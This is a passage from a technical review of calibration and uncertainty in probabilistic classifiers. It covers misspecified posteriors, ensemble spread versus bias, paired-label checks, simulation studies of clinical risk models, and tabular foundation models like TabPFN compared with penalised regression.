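Many of the repairs that Jewson describes address a different problem. Under a wrong model, the width of the posterior may not match how much the best-fitting parameter varies between samples, so a 95% interval may contain the nearest parameter value more or less often than 95% of the time. One repair raises the likelihood to a power w, usually below 1. For a single rate, this multiplies the counts by w, so 200 cases with w = 0.5 give the same spread as 100 cases. A well-chosen w can correct the intervals for the nearest parameter value. But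 with any fixed w, the spread still shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and the distance from the nearest value to the truth stays the same.

*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) instead favours posteriors whose averaged predictions describe the data well. In its example, the mean of the standard posterior moves away from the true parameters as the model gets worse, and more data would still make that posterior narrow towards a single point. The alternative is also biased but stays wide enough for its predictions to cover the observations. This would help less with 0-or-1 outcomes, because the averaged prediction for a case is then a single probability. Two posteriors with the same mean probabilities but different widths therefore fit the labels equally well.

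### Spread that leaves out bias

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (*Position*, 2025, revised 2026) extend this complaint to almost every method that measures uncertainty by spread, including Bayesian neural networks and ensembles of separately trained networks. They argue that such methods cannot account for bias, because measuring bias requires knowing the truth.

Their main illustration is a simulated regression problem, in which the target is a number and not a class:

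$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, x^4).$$

When x is below 0.4, there is little noise, but the curve goes through more than seven full oscillations. For larger x, the curve is smooth and the noise is large. Jiménez and colleagues trained ten neural networks on the same data from different random starting points. Where x is below 0.4, the networks smoothed over the oscillations and missed the true curve by a wide margin, yet the spread among their predictions was small. Their noise estimates there were also too high, because they included these misses. The model with two pairs of groups makes the same mistake, estimating the noise at 0.20 when the true value is 0.19.

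Jiménez and colleagues repeated the simulation with several methods and sample sizes. The bias in the table is the square of their reported average deviation, so it is a lower limit for the average squared bias.

| Method | Spread (variance), 100 cases | Squared bias, 100 cases | Spread (variance), 500 cases | Squared bias, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
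| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.017 |

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method with a prior over whole curves, dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, and the last two methods approximate the posterior of a network's weights. For the first three, the spread is smaller than the bias at both sample sizes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has too much spread instead. With 100 cases its variance is above 2, although the true curve stays between −1 and 1. Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to its failure to learn the curve. Spread is therefore a poor guide to error here, and it can be too large as well as too small.

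They also argue that an ensemble misses part of the variance because its members all learn from the same sample. To measure the full variance, they drew 20 samples and trained ten networks on each. With 100 cases, the variance across all these networks was 0.041, about six times the ensemble's 0.007. They also divided records of New York taxi trips into 100 separate training sets, and there the full variance was about 0.013 and the ensemble's was 0.008.

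A posterior's spread includes the bias that its own prior causes, on average, if the prior is right. With a Beta(2,2) prior and ten cases, for example, the average posterior variance of 0.0143 is the sum of the sampling variance, 0.0102, and the squared bias from shrinkage, 0.0041. The spread leaves out bias from anything the model treats as impossible, such as a difference between groups A and B. The smoothing in the neural networks falls between these cases because a network of that size could in principle follow the oscillations, but the training procedure favours smoother curves.

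### Why epistemic calibration does not test the spread

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a way to check whether the spread is too large or too small for classifiers that give each case a whole distribution Ψ of possible probabilities. For a Bayesian model, Ψ consists of the probabilities that different draws from the posterior imply. For a random forest, it consists of the predictions of the individual trees. Researchers call the uncertainty in Ψ epistemic because it comes from lack of knowledge, not from chance in the outcomes.

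Hoarau calls a classifier epistemically calibrated if, among cases that receive the same Ψ, the class rate equals the mean of Ψ. Equivalently, the average squared gap between the draws in Ψ and that class rate equals the variance of Ψ. Hoarau interprets this second condition as a check that the stated uncertainty matches the actual error. Hoarau measures departures from it by binning cases according to the predictions of all the draws or trees, then averaging the difference between the squared gap and the variance.

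In a toy problem with two overlapping clouds of points, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated by this measure, as expected when its formula is right. A random forest did worst among the methods that the criterion suits, with an error of 0.07 for ten training cases and 0.007 for more than 50. Hoarau then turned two image collections into yes-or-no tasks, such as telling trucks from everything else. On handwritten digits, most methods had errors near zero. On small colour photographs, two methods that randomly switch off parts of a neural network did well, and the random forest was again the worst, with an error of about 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression was second worst, but only because its error was 0.24 on the truck task; its error was close to zero on the other nine.

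The criterion does not do what Hoarau wants, however. Let μ and v be the mean and variance of Ψ, let φ be a draw from it, and let r be the class rate among the cases that receive it. Expanding the square as in the bias–variance split gives

$$E\big[(\varphi - r)^2\big] = v + (\mu - r)^2.$$

Setting the left side equal to v cancels the variance, whatever its size, and leaves (μ − r)² = 0. Hoarau's own proof includes this step. If the class rate is 0.3, draws of 0.29 and 0.31 satisfy the criterion, and so do draws of 0 and 0.6, whose variance is 900 times as large. The criterion tests only the mean, but it is still stricter than ordinary calibration because, among cases with the same mean, the mean must match the class rate separately at each spread.

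Binning brings the variance back, but not usefully. Hoarau first averages each tree's predictions over the cases in a bin, which removes much of the disagreement between trees about individual cases. The variance on the other side of the comparison comes from each case separately, so it keeps all of that disagreement. A forest of erratic trees can therefore have a large measured error even if its mean is right in every bin. This probably explains much of the forest's 0.04 on the photographs. If that figure came from the means alone, the typical gap between mean and class rate would be 0.2, but the forest's ordinary calibration error was between 0.01 and 0.04.

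### Two labels for the same case

Two independent labels per case can separate grouping loss from noise, which one label generally cannot do. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that assigns many X-rays a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, with doctors evenly split on each, or half of the scans may clearly need a cast and half clearly not. If two doctors label each scan independently, they will disagree on about half of the scans in the first case and none in the second.

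In general, two independent labels Y₁ and Y₂ for a case with true probability p are both positive with probability p². Among cases that share a prediction and have a class rate c,

$$P(Y_1 = Y_2 = 1) - c^2 = E[p^2] - c^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

Groups A and B together have a class rate of 0.2, and both labels are positive for 5% of their cases, the average of 0.01 and 0.09. The variance of the true probability, which is the grouping loss at their shared prediction, is therefore 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01. If both groups had a true probability of 0.2, both labels would be positive for 4% of cases. A researcher who already knows the class rate needs about 2,000 cases with two labels each to bring the standard error down to half of this one-percentage-point difference.

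The same calculation can test a posterior variance. Suppose many groups have true rates that follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, and we have ten training cases from each. Groups with three positives have a posterior mean of 0.357 and a posterior variance of 0.0153. If this mean and variance are right, two new cases from such a group will both be positive with probability 1/7 (0.143). If the true rates had no spread around 0.357, the probability would be 0.128.

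Ahdritz and colleagues call a classifier higher-order calibrated if the true probabilities p of the cases that receive a distribution Ψ follow Ψ. Hoarau's criterion lacks this condition, which requires no assumption about the truth or the model. With k labels per case, a researcher can estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ among cases with the same prediction, so two labels per case are enough to check a variance. The distance from full higher-order calibration falls in proportion to 1/√k.

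Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, turn the two-label version into a single error measure for classifiers that output a mean m and a variance σ². This measure adds the average gap between m and the class rate to the average gap between m² + σ² and the true average of p². Without smoothing, the estimate of this error may not improve however many cases the researcher collects, so they add a little random noise to the classifier's outputs. The error of their estimate then falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, and no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. The calculation also provides corrected values for m and σ².

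Paired labels can help in training, too. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a network to jointly predict two labels of the same case. If the network has learned the true probability, seeing the first label should not change its prediction for the second. Any change measures its uncertainty about that probability. In the pair of groups A and B, the prediction for a first positive label is 0.2, but after a positive label it rises to 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, because the case is more likely to come from B. Multiplying 0.2 by the increase of 0.05 gives the variance, 0.01. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the predictions for pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the average squared difference between the network's predictions and the true probabilities.

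They tested the method on photographs that more than 50 people had each labelled, so p(x) was approximately the share who chose a given label. In a harder version they added classes and scrambled the centre of each picture. The figures are sums over all classes.

| Method | Stated variance | Actual squared error | Stated variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
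| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| The same, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled in the harder version, while its stated variance did not change. Training on pairs barely affected the accuracy of the predictions, but the stated variance was now about right. Johnson and colleagues had no need of a correct prior for this, only of a second label for each picture. (Pairs of labels also allow a direct estimate of the squared error, to which a later section returns.)

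Many outcomes cannot be labeled twice for the same case. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a patient's health outcome happens only once. But p(x) depends only on the recorded features, so two patients with identical features have the same p(x), and their outcomes are independent labels for it. If the features are few and coarse enough that such matches are common, a researcher can check the stated variances with ordinary records.

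## Simulations in which the true probabilities are known

With two labels for each case, a researcher can find the average error among cases that share a prediction. To find the error in each prediction, she needs p(x), which she knows for certain only if she chose it herself. In a simulation, she chooses a formula for p(x), draws cases, generates their labels with those probabilities, trains a classifier on some of the cases, and subtracts p(x) from each prediction. By repeating this with new training samples, she can also separate bias from variance.

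Known probabilities also make comparisons more precise, because the score no longer depends on how each test case turned out. In the four-group population, the calibrated pairs' advantage of 0.01 over the overconfident pairs has a standard error of 0.009 with 100 labelled test cases and 0.002 with 100 cases of known probability. Reaching the smaller standard error with labelled cases would take about 2,000 of them.

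The drawback is that the researcher also chooses the formula for the true probabilities. A method whose assumptions match that formula will do well, but the researcher can't tell from the simulation whether risks in a hospital follow a similar one. Sadatsafavi and Riley tried to limit this problem. Drawing coefficients from a normal distribution would have favoured the ridge prior, so they used a double exponential distribution, which produces more values near zero and more large ones. But all the coefficients still had the same spread, which, as they acknowledge, also suits a prior that shrinks every coefficient equally.

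### Averaged trees on two overlapping classes

*Improved Class Probability Estimates from Decision Tree Models* (Margineantu and Dietterich, 2002) reports an early simulation of this kind. The 1,000 training cases came from two equally common classes. Each case had a single feature, which followed a different normal distribution in each class, so the true probability at any feature value could be calculated from the two densities.

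Margineantu and Dietterich compared two ways of averaging decision trees. Provost and Domingos had proposed bagging about 30 trees, which means growing each tree on a random resample of the training set and averaging the estimates, with the Laplace correction applied at the leaves. Margineantu and Dietterich's "option trees" also use bagging, but they grow a new tree for each test case, follow only the branches that the case belongs to, and try up to three different splits at each step. Their leaves use raw frequencies.

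The bagged smoothed trees ranked 1,000 new cases almost correctly, but all their estimates were between 0.3 and 0.7, even when the true probability was close to 0 or 1. The option trees' estimates covered the whole range and clustered around the true values, but two cases with nearly identical true probabilities could receive estimates more than 0.2 apart.

The squeezed range is a bias, since a distortion that follows the true probability so regularly would presumably recur in other training samples. Part of it comes from the Laplace correction. A leaf with two training cases, both in the class, gives 0.75 instead of 1, and averaging many such trees cannot remove this error. But the ordering became much worse when Margineantu and Dietterich removed the correction, so the correction had also been reducing the variance. They attribute the option trees' scatter to variance, but they used only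 one training sample, so they could not measure bias or variance directly.

They did not report squared errors, but the plots show roughly how large they are. A case with a true probability near 0 and an estimate of 0.3 has a squared error of about 0.09. Two neighbouring cases with estimates 0.2 apart have squared errors of only 0.01 each if their true probability is halfway between the estimates. The squeezed estimates are also useless with some fixed thresholds. For example, if the harms of mistakes justify acting on any probability above 0.2, the bagged smoothed trees' estimates exceed the threshold for every case. Because these trees order the cases almost perfectly, recalibration could repair most of their error. It could not remove the option trees' scatter, which is grouping loss.

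Margineantu and Dietterich also compared the methods on 16 real data sets with randomly generated misclassification costs. The option trees won noticeably more often on 15 of them. This fits the simulation, although costs on real data don't measure how far the estimates were from the true probabilities.

### Posterior means against plug-in predictions

Sadatsafavi and Riley address the Bayesian case more directly, using simulations to measure how much a modeller gains by reporting the posterior mean of a patient's risk instead of the plug-in prediction. They simulated every combination of three event rates (5%, 15% and 30%), three sizes for the true model (5, 10 or 30 predictors), three sizes for the fitted model and three sample sizes (2.5, 5 or 10 expected events per predictor), for 81 designs in all. With ten predictors and a 5% event rate, 2.5 events per predictor means 25 events among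 500 patients. They ran 4,500 simulations in all and fitted each model with the four priors described earlier (flat, Jeffreys, log-F(2,2) and ridge).

The main measure was standardised net benefit. For a treatment threshold z, it counts the treated patients who would have had the event, subtracts z/(1 − z) for each treated patient who would not, and divides by the total number of events. It then subtracts the same quantity for the better default policy, treating everyone or treating no one. A gain of 0.01 is equivalent to treating another 1% of the patients who would have the event, with no additional unnecessary treatment. The thresholds were the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the true risks.

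The table gives the change in standardised net benefit from replacing the plug-in prediction with the posterior mean at 2.5 events per predictor. The numbers in parentheses are the events per predictor that the plug-in prediction would have needed for the same net benefit. Sadatsafavi and Riley estimated these by fitting a learning curve to the results at the three sample sizes.

| Prior | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
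|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.022 (4.1) | +0.013 (3.2) | −0.013 (2.1) |
| Jeffreys | +0.011 (3.9) | +0.005 (2.9) | −0.009 (2.2) |
| Log-F(2,2) | +0.014 (3.8) | +0.009 (3.1) | −0.005 (2.3) |
| Ridge | +0.005 (3.3) | +0.003 (2.7) | −0.004 (2.3) |

At the low threshold, averaging over the posterior helped as much as having between a third and two thirds more data. But every model had a negative net benefit there, so with this few events a doctor would have done better to follow the default policy. At the high threshold, the posterior mean was worse than the plug-in prediction under all four priors. With ten events per predictor, the gains and losses were all 0.002 or less.

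The loss at the high threshold probably occurs because averaging over a normal posterior pulls predictions towards 0.5. Overconfident predictions are too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk ones, so a correction should pull them towards the average risk instead. When the average risk is 5% or 15%, pulling towards 0.5 raises nearly all predictions, which improves those that were too low but worsens those that were already too high. Consistent with this, the posterior mean improved the calibration slope by about 0.05 in the smallest samples but raised the average prediction above the true event rate by a similar proportion.

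A shrinkage prior pulls predictions towards the average risk, as long as it doesn't shrink the intercept. With 2.5 events per predictor, replacing the flat prior with the ridge prior raised the net benefit of the plug-in prediction at all three thresholds. At the low threshold, net benefit rose from −0.036 to −0.007, a larger gain than averaging gave under the flat prior. At the middle threshold, averaging gave the larger gain, 0.013 compared with 0.007 from changing the prior.

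Sadatsafavi and Riley found only small differences in mean squared error between the methods. They calculated this error from the true probabilities but included the variation in the outcomes, so it equals the expected Brier score, most of which is noise. For example, a sample with ten predictors, a 15% event rate and 2.5 events per predictor has 167 patients. The noise is around 0.1, and the squared error from the true probabilities is about 0.007, using the approximation k/n from the section on many features. Reducing the squared error from the true probabilities by a quarter would lower the total score by less than 2%, so a small difference in their measure could still be important. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true risks, which excludes the noise, was lower for the posterior mean in small samples.

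#### Heart-attack patients

The same paper includes a test on real patients, whose true risks are unknown. Sadatsafavi and Riley repeatedly drew samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 from 40,830 heart-attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days, and checked each model on the patients left out of its sample. The posterior mean had a higher average net benefit than the plug-in prediction for every prior, sample size and threshold (2%, 5% and 10%), although one difference was within simulation error.

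To match the posterior mean from 250 patients with the flat prior, the plug-in prediction would have needed 520 patients at the 2% threshold, 369 at 5% and 273 at 10%. With the Jeffreys prior, it would have needed 327, 279 and 266. To match the posterior mean from 1,000 patients, it would have needed between 1,067 and 1,392, so the posterior mean's advantage was mostly gone.

The flat prior's posterior mean also had a higher squared error than its plug-in prediction in small samples. One likely cause is a rare predictor value. About 3.5% of the patients had an uncommon heart-attack location, or roughly nine in a sample of 250. If those nine die at the average rate of 7%, there is about an even chance that none of them dies. If none does, the maximum likelihood estimate of the coefficient goes towards minus infinity, and the software stops at a large negative value with an enormous standard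 error. Averaging over a normal distribution that wide gives a risk close to 0.5. Giving 3.5% of patients a risk of 0.5 instead of 0.07 would add about 0.006 to the average squared error. Sadatsafavi and Riley recommend a proper prior unless the sample is very large.

#### Intervals

Sadatsafavi and Riley knew the simulated risks, so they could check whether the posterior has the right width. With the flat, Jeffreys and log-F priors, 94% to 96% of the 95% intervals contained the true value, even at 2.5 events per predictor. With the approximate ridge method, 92% to 93% did. Sampling from the exact ridge posterior was slower but raised this to about 95%.

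However, when the fitted model left out predictors that mattered, the target was the risk that the same model would give after fitting to the whole simulated population, rather than the true risk. The good coverage therefore confirms that the posterior describes sampling error well, but it is no evidence about the error from a wrong formula.

#### Variable shrinkage

Ridge's performance varied more than these results show. When the fitted model was small, ridge sometimes shrank nearly all the effects to zero and gave almost the same risk to everyone. *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* (2024) reports the same tendency over 1,000 simulations per scenario. Ridge and a related method, the lasso, improved the calibration slope on average but shrank too much in the smallest samples, and their slopes varied more from sample to sample than those of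 maximum likelihood. Firth's method, which is equivalent to using the Jeffreys prior, varied little but barely reduced the overconfidence. Adjusting the choice of penalty for the smaller samples used in cross-validation brought the slopes closer to 1 and made them less variable.

The average slope can be near 1 even when individual samples have slopes of 0.7 and 1.4. *To tune or not to tune* (2021), a simulation study of ridge regression, therefore averages the squared logarithm of each sample's slope, so that slopes below and above 1 both count as errors. It also reports the root mean squared distance between predicted and true event probabilities, which is the square root of this report's squared error from the truth.

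### Networks that learn from a simulator

Simulated data can also serve to train the classifier. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the prior-data fitted network, a neural network that performs approximate Bayesian prediction after practising on a huge number of artificial data sets. The training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task from a prior, for example a set of logistic regression coefficients.
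2. Draw a data set from that task.
3. Hide the label of one case and give the network everything else.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its log loss on the hidden label.

To see why this leads to Bayesian predictions, consider all the simulated data sets that have the same visible cases D and the same features x for the hidden case. The tasks behind them follow the posterior, as in the proof of the calibration guarantee. The share of hidden labels equal to 1 is therefore the posterior mean m. If the network answers q, its average log loss on these data sets is

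$$-m\log q - (1-m)\log(1-q) = H(m) + \mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,q),$$

where H(m) is the loss from answering m itself and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Log loss is strictly proper, so q = m is the best answer. A simulator could, for example, draw a rate from Beta(2,2), then ten cases and one more. Among the simulated data sets with three positives in ten, the extra case is positive 5/14 of the time, so a well-trained network answers 0.357 without anyone giving it the formula for the posterior.

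In practice two data sets are almost never identical, so the network has to generalise from similar ones, and its answer is approximate. Müller and colleagues tested the approximation on Gaussian processes, for which the exact posterior is available. The network's means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones and became more accurate with more training data sets. When the exact answer was not available, the network came closer to the Bayesian prediction than two standard approximations did and ran more than 200 times faster.

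The modeller needs no formula for the prior, only a simulator that draws tasks from it. In *TabPFN*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) built a network of this kind for small tables of data. The network is trained only once. A user then supplies labelled cases and some new cases, and the network returns probabilities for the new cases in a single pass without changing its parameters. Developers revise the prior by changing the simulator. For the current version, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes adding more realistic tables with many features, variables with many categories, and test cases from a different group than the training cases. The model also averages eight predictions, each from a differently arranged copy of the table. An exact Bayesian prediction would not depend on the arrangement, so averaging reduces an error that comes from the network, not the data.

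The calibration guarantee for a posterior mean holds only on average over tables that resemble the simulator's output. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) raises the same caution about using such models to predict loan defaults. Even for suitable tables, predictions from a small sample stay close to what is typical in the simulator's output. *TabCUQ* (Shi, Liu and Guo, 2026) found in simulations that TabPFN often has a noticeable bias with small tables, as well as variance from one table to the next.

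Shi and colleagues estimate the bias and variance by adding random noise to the outcomes and rerunning the model many times. The spread of the new estimates measures the variance, and the largest shift from the original estimate provides a margin for the bias. Intervals that ignored the bias often missed the true value. Intervals with this margin generally contained it 95% of the time, but were about twice as wide as intervals calculated from the true bias and variance. Most of this work concerns averages of numerical outcomes, which correspond to p(x) when the outcome is 0 or 1.

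### Three pretrained models against penalised regression

TabPFN and its successors are tabular foundation models. Their pretraining might let them estimate risks accurately from fewer patients than ordinary regression needs. Ebrahim Khaled Ebrahim tested this in October 2026 in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*. He registered the protocol before the main run, including the rules for calling one method better than another.

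Ebrahim compared TabPFN-3.5 and two rival models, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with FLIC, a logistic regression that applies Firth's penalty and then resets the intercept so that the average prediction equals the observed event rate. The 48 core scenarios combined event rates of 3%, 10% and 30% with samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients and four shapes for the true risk: linear in the log-odds, smoothly curved, with interactions, and with a lopsided link between the score and the risk. They used eight predictors, one of them irrelevant. Ten more scenarios added complications such as 22 columns of pure noise.

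The primary measure was the true integrated calibration index (true ICI). Ebrahim plotted the true risks against the predictions, drew a smooth curve through them and averaged the absolute distance between each prediction and the curve. This average of |f(x) − c(x)| is an absolute version of the calibration loss. It leaves out grouping loss, so it measures calibration error rather than the full squared error.

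#### Calibration error

On this measure, TabPFN-3.5 beat FLIC in 4 of the 48 core scenarios and was equivalent to it in the rest. Mitra-v2 beat FLIC in 2 scenarios and the comparison was inconclusive in another 2, while TabICLv2 beat FLIC in 4 and did worse in 4. Both were equivalent to FLIC in their remaining scenarios. All the wins came with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, where a sample contains about six events.

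Ebrahim counted two methods as equivalent if their true ICIs differed by less than 0.01, or by less than 0.003 at the 3% event rate. These margins are so wide that in 12 of the 48 scenarios, even predicting the exact true risk counted as equivalent to FLIC. Other methods therefore had little room to beat FLIC, except where FLIC performed poorly.

The calibration slopes distinguish the methods better. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, FLIC's median slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, indicating substantial overconfidence. If FLIC is right for patients at 10% risk, a slope of 0.73 means that patients it puts at 50% risk have a true risk of about 36%. TabICLv2's median slope was between 0.83 and 0.85. TabPFN-3.5 was slightly underconfident, with medians between 1.02 and 1.19 at 200 and 500 patients, and Mitra-v2's slope was mostly close to 1. At a 3% event rate, FLIC's median slope in the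 linear scenario fell to 0.53.

FLIC's penalty is a weak prior that shrinks little, so much of the overconfidence remains with 20 events for eight predictors. The pretrained models' prior comes from millions of simulated tables. It shrinks more in small samples, and for TabPFN-3.5 it sometimes shrank slightly too much for these tasks.

#### How often 3,000 patients were enough

Ebrahim also counted how often a single sample produced a weakly calibrated model. He defined this as a model whose average prediction was within 0.01 of the true average (0.003 at the 3% event rate), whose overall level of log-odds was within 0.1 of the truth, and whose slope was between 0.9 and 1.1. The table gives the share of 3,000-patient samples that met this standard, as a range over the four shapes.

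| Method | 3% event rate | 10% event rate | 30% event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | 35–50% | 63–78% | 75–83% |
| TabICLv2 | 1–3% | 8–13% | 29–39% |

FLIC's formula was exactly right in the linear scenario, so its failures there came almost entirely from sampling error. The variance formula for an intercept-only model gives a rough idea of how often they occur. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, the standard error of the overall log-odds is 0.06, so chance alone moves the estimate by more than 0.1 in about one sample in ten. At a 3% event rate, the standard error is 0.11, and this happens in about one sample in three. Errors in the slope cause further failures.

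Pretraining did not change this. A prior learned from other tables can make a model less overconfident, but only the sample contains information about how common the event is among these patients.

#### A default setting

Much of TabICLv2's poor result came from its softmax temperature, a constant that divides the log-odds before the model computes the final probability. TabPFN-3.5 uses a temperature of 1.0, which has no effect, while TabICLv2 uses 0.9, which makes every prediction more extreme. It turns a 10% risk into 8% and a 3% risk into 2.1%. If the original log-odds were right, the calibration slope becomes exactly 0.9, the edge of the range that Ebrahim accepted, and TabICLv2's median slope settled near 0.9 in large samples. At a 3% event rate with 3,000 patients, its average prediction was too low by more than 0.006, a fifth of the true rate.

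Ebrahim then changed the temperature in eight scenarios with a 10% event rate. With a temperature of 1.0 and 3,000 patients, TabICLv2 was weakly calibrated in 62% to 71% of samples, compared with 8% to 13% before the change, and its true ICI fell by about half. Setting TabPFN-3.5's temperature to 0.9 made its calibration worse. The output of a prior-data fitted network approximates a posterior mean only at a temperature of 1, so the argument for its calibration doesn't apply at other temperatures.

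#### Randomly chosen designs

The core scenarios all had eight predictors. To check whether the conclusions depended on such choices, Ebrahim also drew 1,000 random designs with 150 to 4,000 patients, 4 to 30 predictors and event rates from 2% to 40%. The pretrained models did better in these designs. A statistical model fitted to the results predicted that their true ICI would be more than 0.01 lower than FLIC's in 25% of designs for TabICLv2 and 38% for Mitra-v2, with TabPFN-3.5 in between. It did not predict an ICI more than 0.01 higher than FLIC's for any of them in any design. The gains were mostly in small samples with many predictors.

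The fitted model's predictions agreed with the actual core results in only 12 to 15 of the 48 scenarios, and in none of those with 200 patients. The form of the fitted model may partly explain this, because 26 to 29 scenarios agreed when Ebrahim allowed the effect of sample size to depend on the number of predictors. Still, the core scenarios alone would suggest that the pretrained models help only with very rare events, while the random designs suggest that they also help when there are many predictors. A logistic regression with 30 predictors has far more variance than one with eight, so a good prior can help more.

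To make the simulation more realistic, Ebrahim took the features from real stroke, trauma and intensive-care patients and calculated the true risk with a known formula. TabPFN-3.5 had median slopes between 0.97 and 1.08, much as before. FLIC did worse than in the artificial populations. Its median slope was below 1 at every sample size, and for the trauma patients it was 0.81 to 0.83 even with a sample of 3,000, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 in the core scenarios. Ebrahim labels this part of the study exploratory because computing limits forced changes to the protocol.

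#### Recalibrating on 100 or 500 patients

Ebrahim also recalibrated the models on a second sample of patients, using logistic recalibration, which fits a new intercept and slope to the log-odds. After recalibration on 500 patients, the pretrained models and FLIC were equivalent in nearly every scenario. Recalibration helped greatly when the original model was poor. With 200 training patients and a 3% event rate in the linear scenario, it cut FLIC's true ICI from 0.019 to 0.008.

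Recalibrating on only 100 patients made calibration worse. For TabPFN-3.5 trained on 500 patients in the linear scenario with a 10% event rate, it raised the true ICI from 0.015 to 0.035. Even 500 patients were too few to improve a model trained on 3,000. In that case it made every method except TabICLv2 worse, adding between 0.004 and 0.011 to the true ICI.

The variance formula for logistic regression explains these numbers. Recalibration estimates two coefficients, so its predictions have a variance of about 2/n times p(1 − p), where n is the number of patients in the second sample. At a 10% event rate, the average absolute error is therefore roughly 0.034 with 100 patients and 0.015 with 500. Recalibration replaces the original calibration error with an error of about this size, so it helps only if the original error was larger. Isotonic regression, a more flexible adjustment that can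 fit any increasing curve, has even more variance and gave the worst results at both sample sizes.

A second sample is more useful when the population changes, because p(x) changes with it. Ebrahim trained models on British stroke patients, 80% of whom had died or were dependent after six months, and applied them to patients in other countries, where the rate was 55%. Every model greatly overestimated risk, with an estimated ICI of 0.20 to 0.22. Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients reduced the ICI to between 0.014 and 0.023. The true risks were unknown in this part of the study, so Ebrahim estimated the ICI from observed outcomes.

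#### How often tests notice

A simulation can also show how reliably researchers would detect miscalibration from outcomes alone. Ebrahim applied 11 statistical tests to evaluation samples of 1,000 to 3,334 patients. The widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed events in ten groups, flagged 35% of models with a true ICI of 0.01, an average gap of one percentage point. A newer grouped test, which Ebrahim helped develop, flagged 40%. At a true ICI of 0.05, the best tests flagged about 98%. A typical validation study is therefore likely to miss an average gap of one percentage point.

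### The error that calibration leaves out

Ebrahim's protocol also defines the average gap between each patient's predicted and true risk, but the main results cover only calibration. We can estimate how much this leaves out for a logistic regression with the correct formula and roughly normal features. With eight predictors, the model has nine coefficients, including the intercept. A calibration curve shows errors in the intercept, which shift all the log-odds, and errors in the overall size of the effects, which stretch them. The other seven directions of error redistribute risk between patients, for example by giving age too much weight and blood pressure too little. Among patients with the same predicted risk, these errors make some predictions too high and others too low, so they cancel out along the curve.

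In a large sample, the estimation error spreads evenly over the nine directions when each is measured in units of its own standard error. Calibration loss is therefore about two ninths of the squared error, and grouping loss is the rest. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, the total squared error is about 9/3,000 × 0.09 = 0.00027, or a typical gap of 0.016 between predicted and true risk. The calibration part is 0.00006, which implies a true ICI of about 0.006. FLIC's actual values were close to this, between 0.006 and 0.009.

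Two methods with the same true ICI can therefore have quite different squared errors. In the scenarios with interactions, FLIC cannot represent the true risk however many patients it is fitted to, whereas a pretrained network can in principle learn the interactions. If it does, it has less grouping loss, which calibration measures do not capture. The calibration results also do not rule out a larger grouping loss for the pretrained models.

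Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, measured the gap between the predicted and true probabilities for each test case, using an older version of TabPFN. They placed cases on geometric shapes such as circles, knots and rolled-up sheets, and chose the true probability at each point. They measured the gap for the class to which TabPFN gave the higher probability. In their largest experiment, the model received 6,667 labelled cases arranged around a distorted circle, at nine levels of difficulty. The average gap was 0.022 on the three easiest levels and 0.244 on the three hardest, and the share of cases in which TabPFN predicted the less likely class rose from 1.5% to 22.3%.

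An average gap of 0.244 implies an average squared error of at least 0.06, which is more than the 0.05 from answering 0.4 for everyone in the four-group population. TabPFN made errors this large with more training cases than Ebrahim used in any sample, so a large training set does not guarantee accurate probabilities when the pattern is unlike the simulator's usual output. However, the harder levels also added noise to the features. If Hu and Ghelichi calculated the true probabilities from the positions before adding the noise, part of the gap comes from lost information that no classifier could have recovered.

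## Measuring the error with real labels

With real data, a researcher usually has a few thousand held-out cases with one label each and no true probabilities. She can estimate the Brier score and the calibration loss from these labels, but she needs the features or more labels for each case to estimate the grouping loss.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts n test cases into B bins by their predictions, often 15 bins of equal width. In each bin she compares the average prediction with the share of cases that belong to the class:

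$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar f_b - \bar y_b\big|,$$

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b. ECE estimates the average of |f(x) − c(x)|, the same quantity as Ebrahim's true ICI. With more than two classes, most researchers apply it only to the class with the highest predicted probability and count a case as positive if that class is correct.

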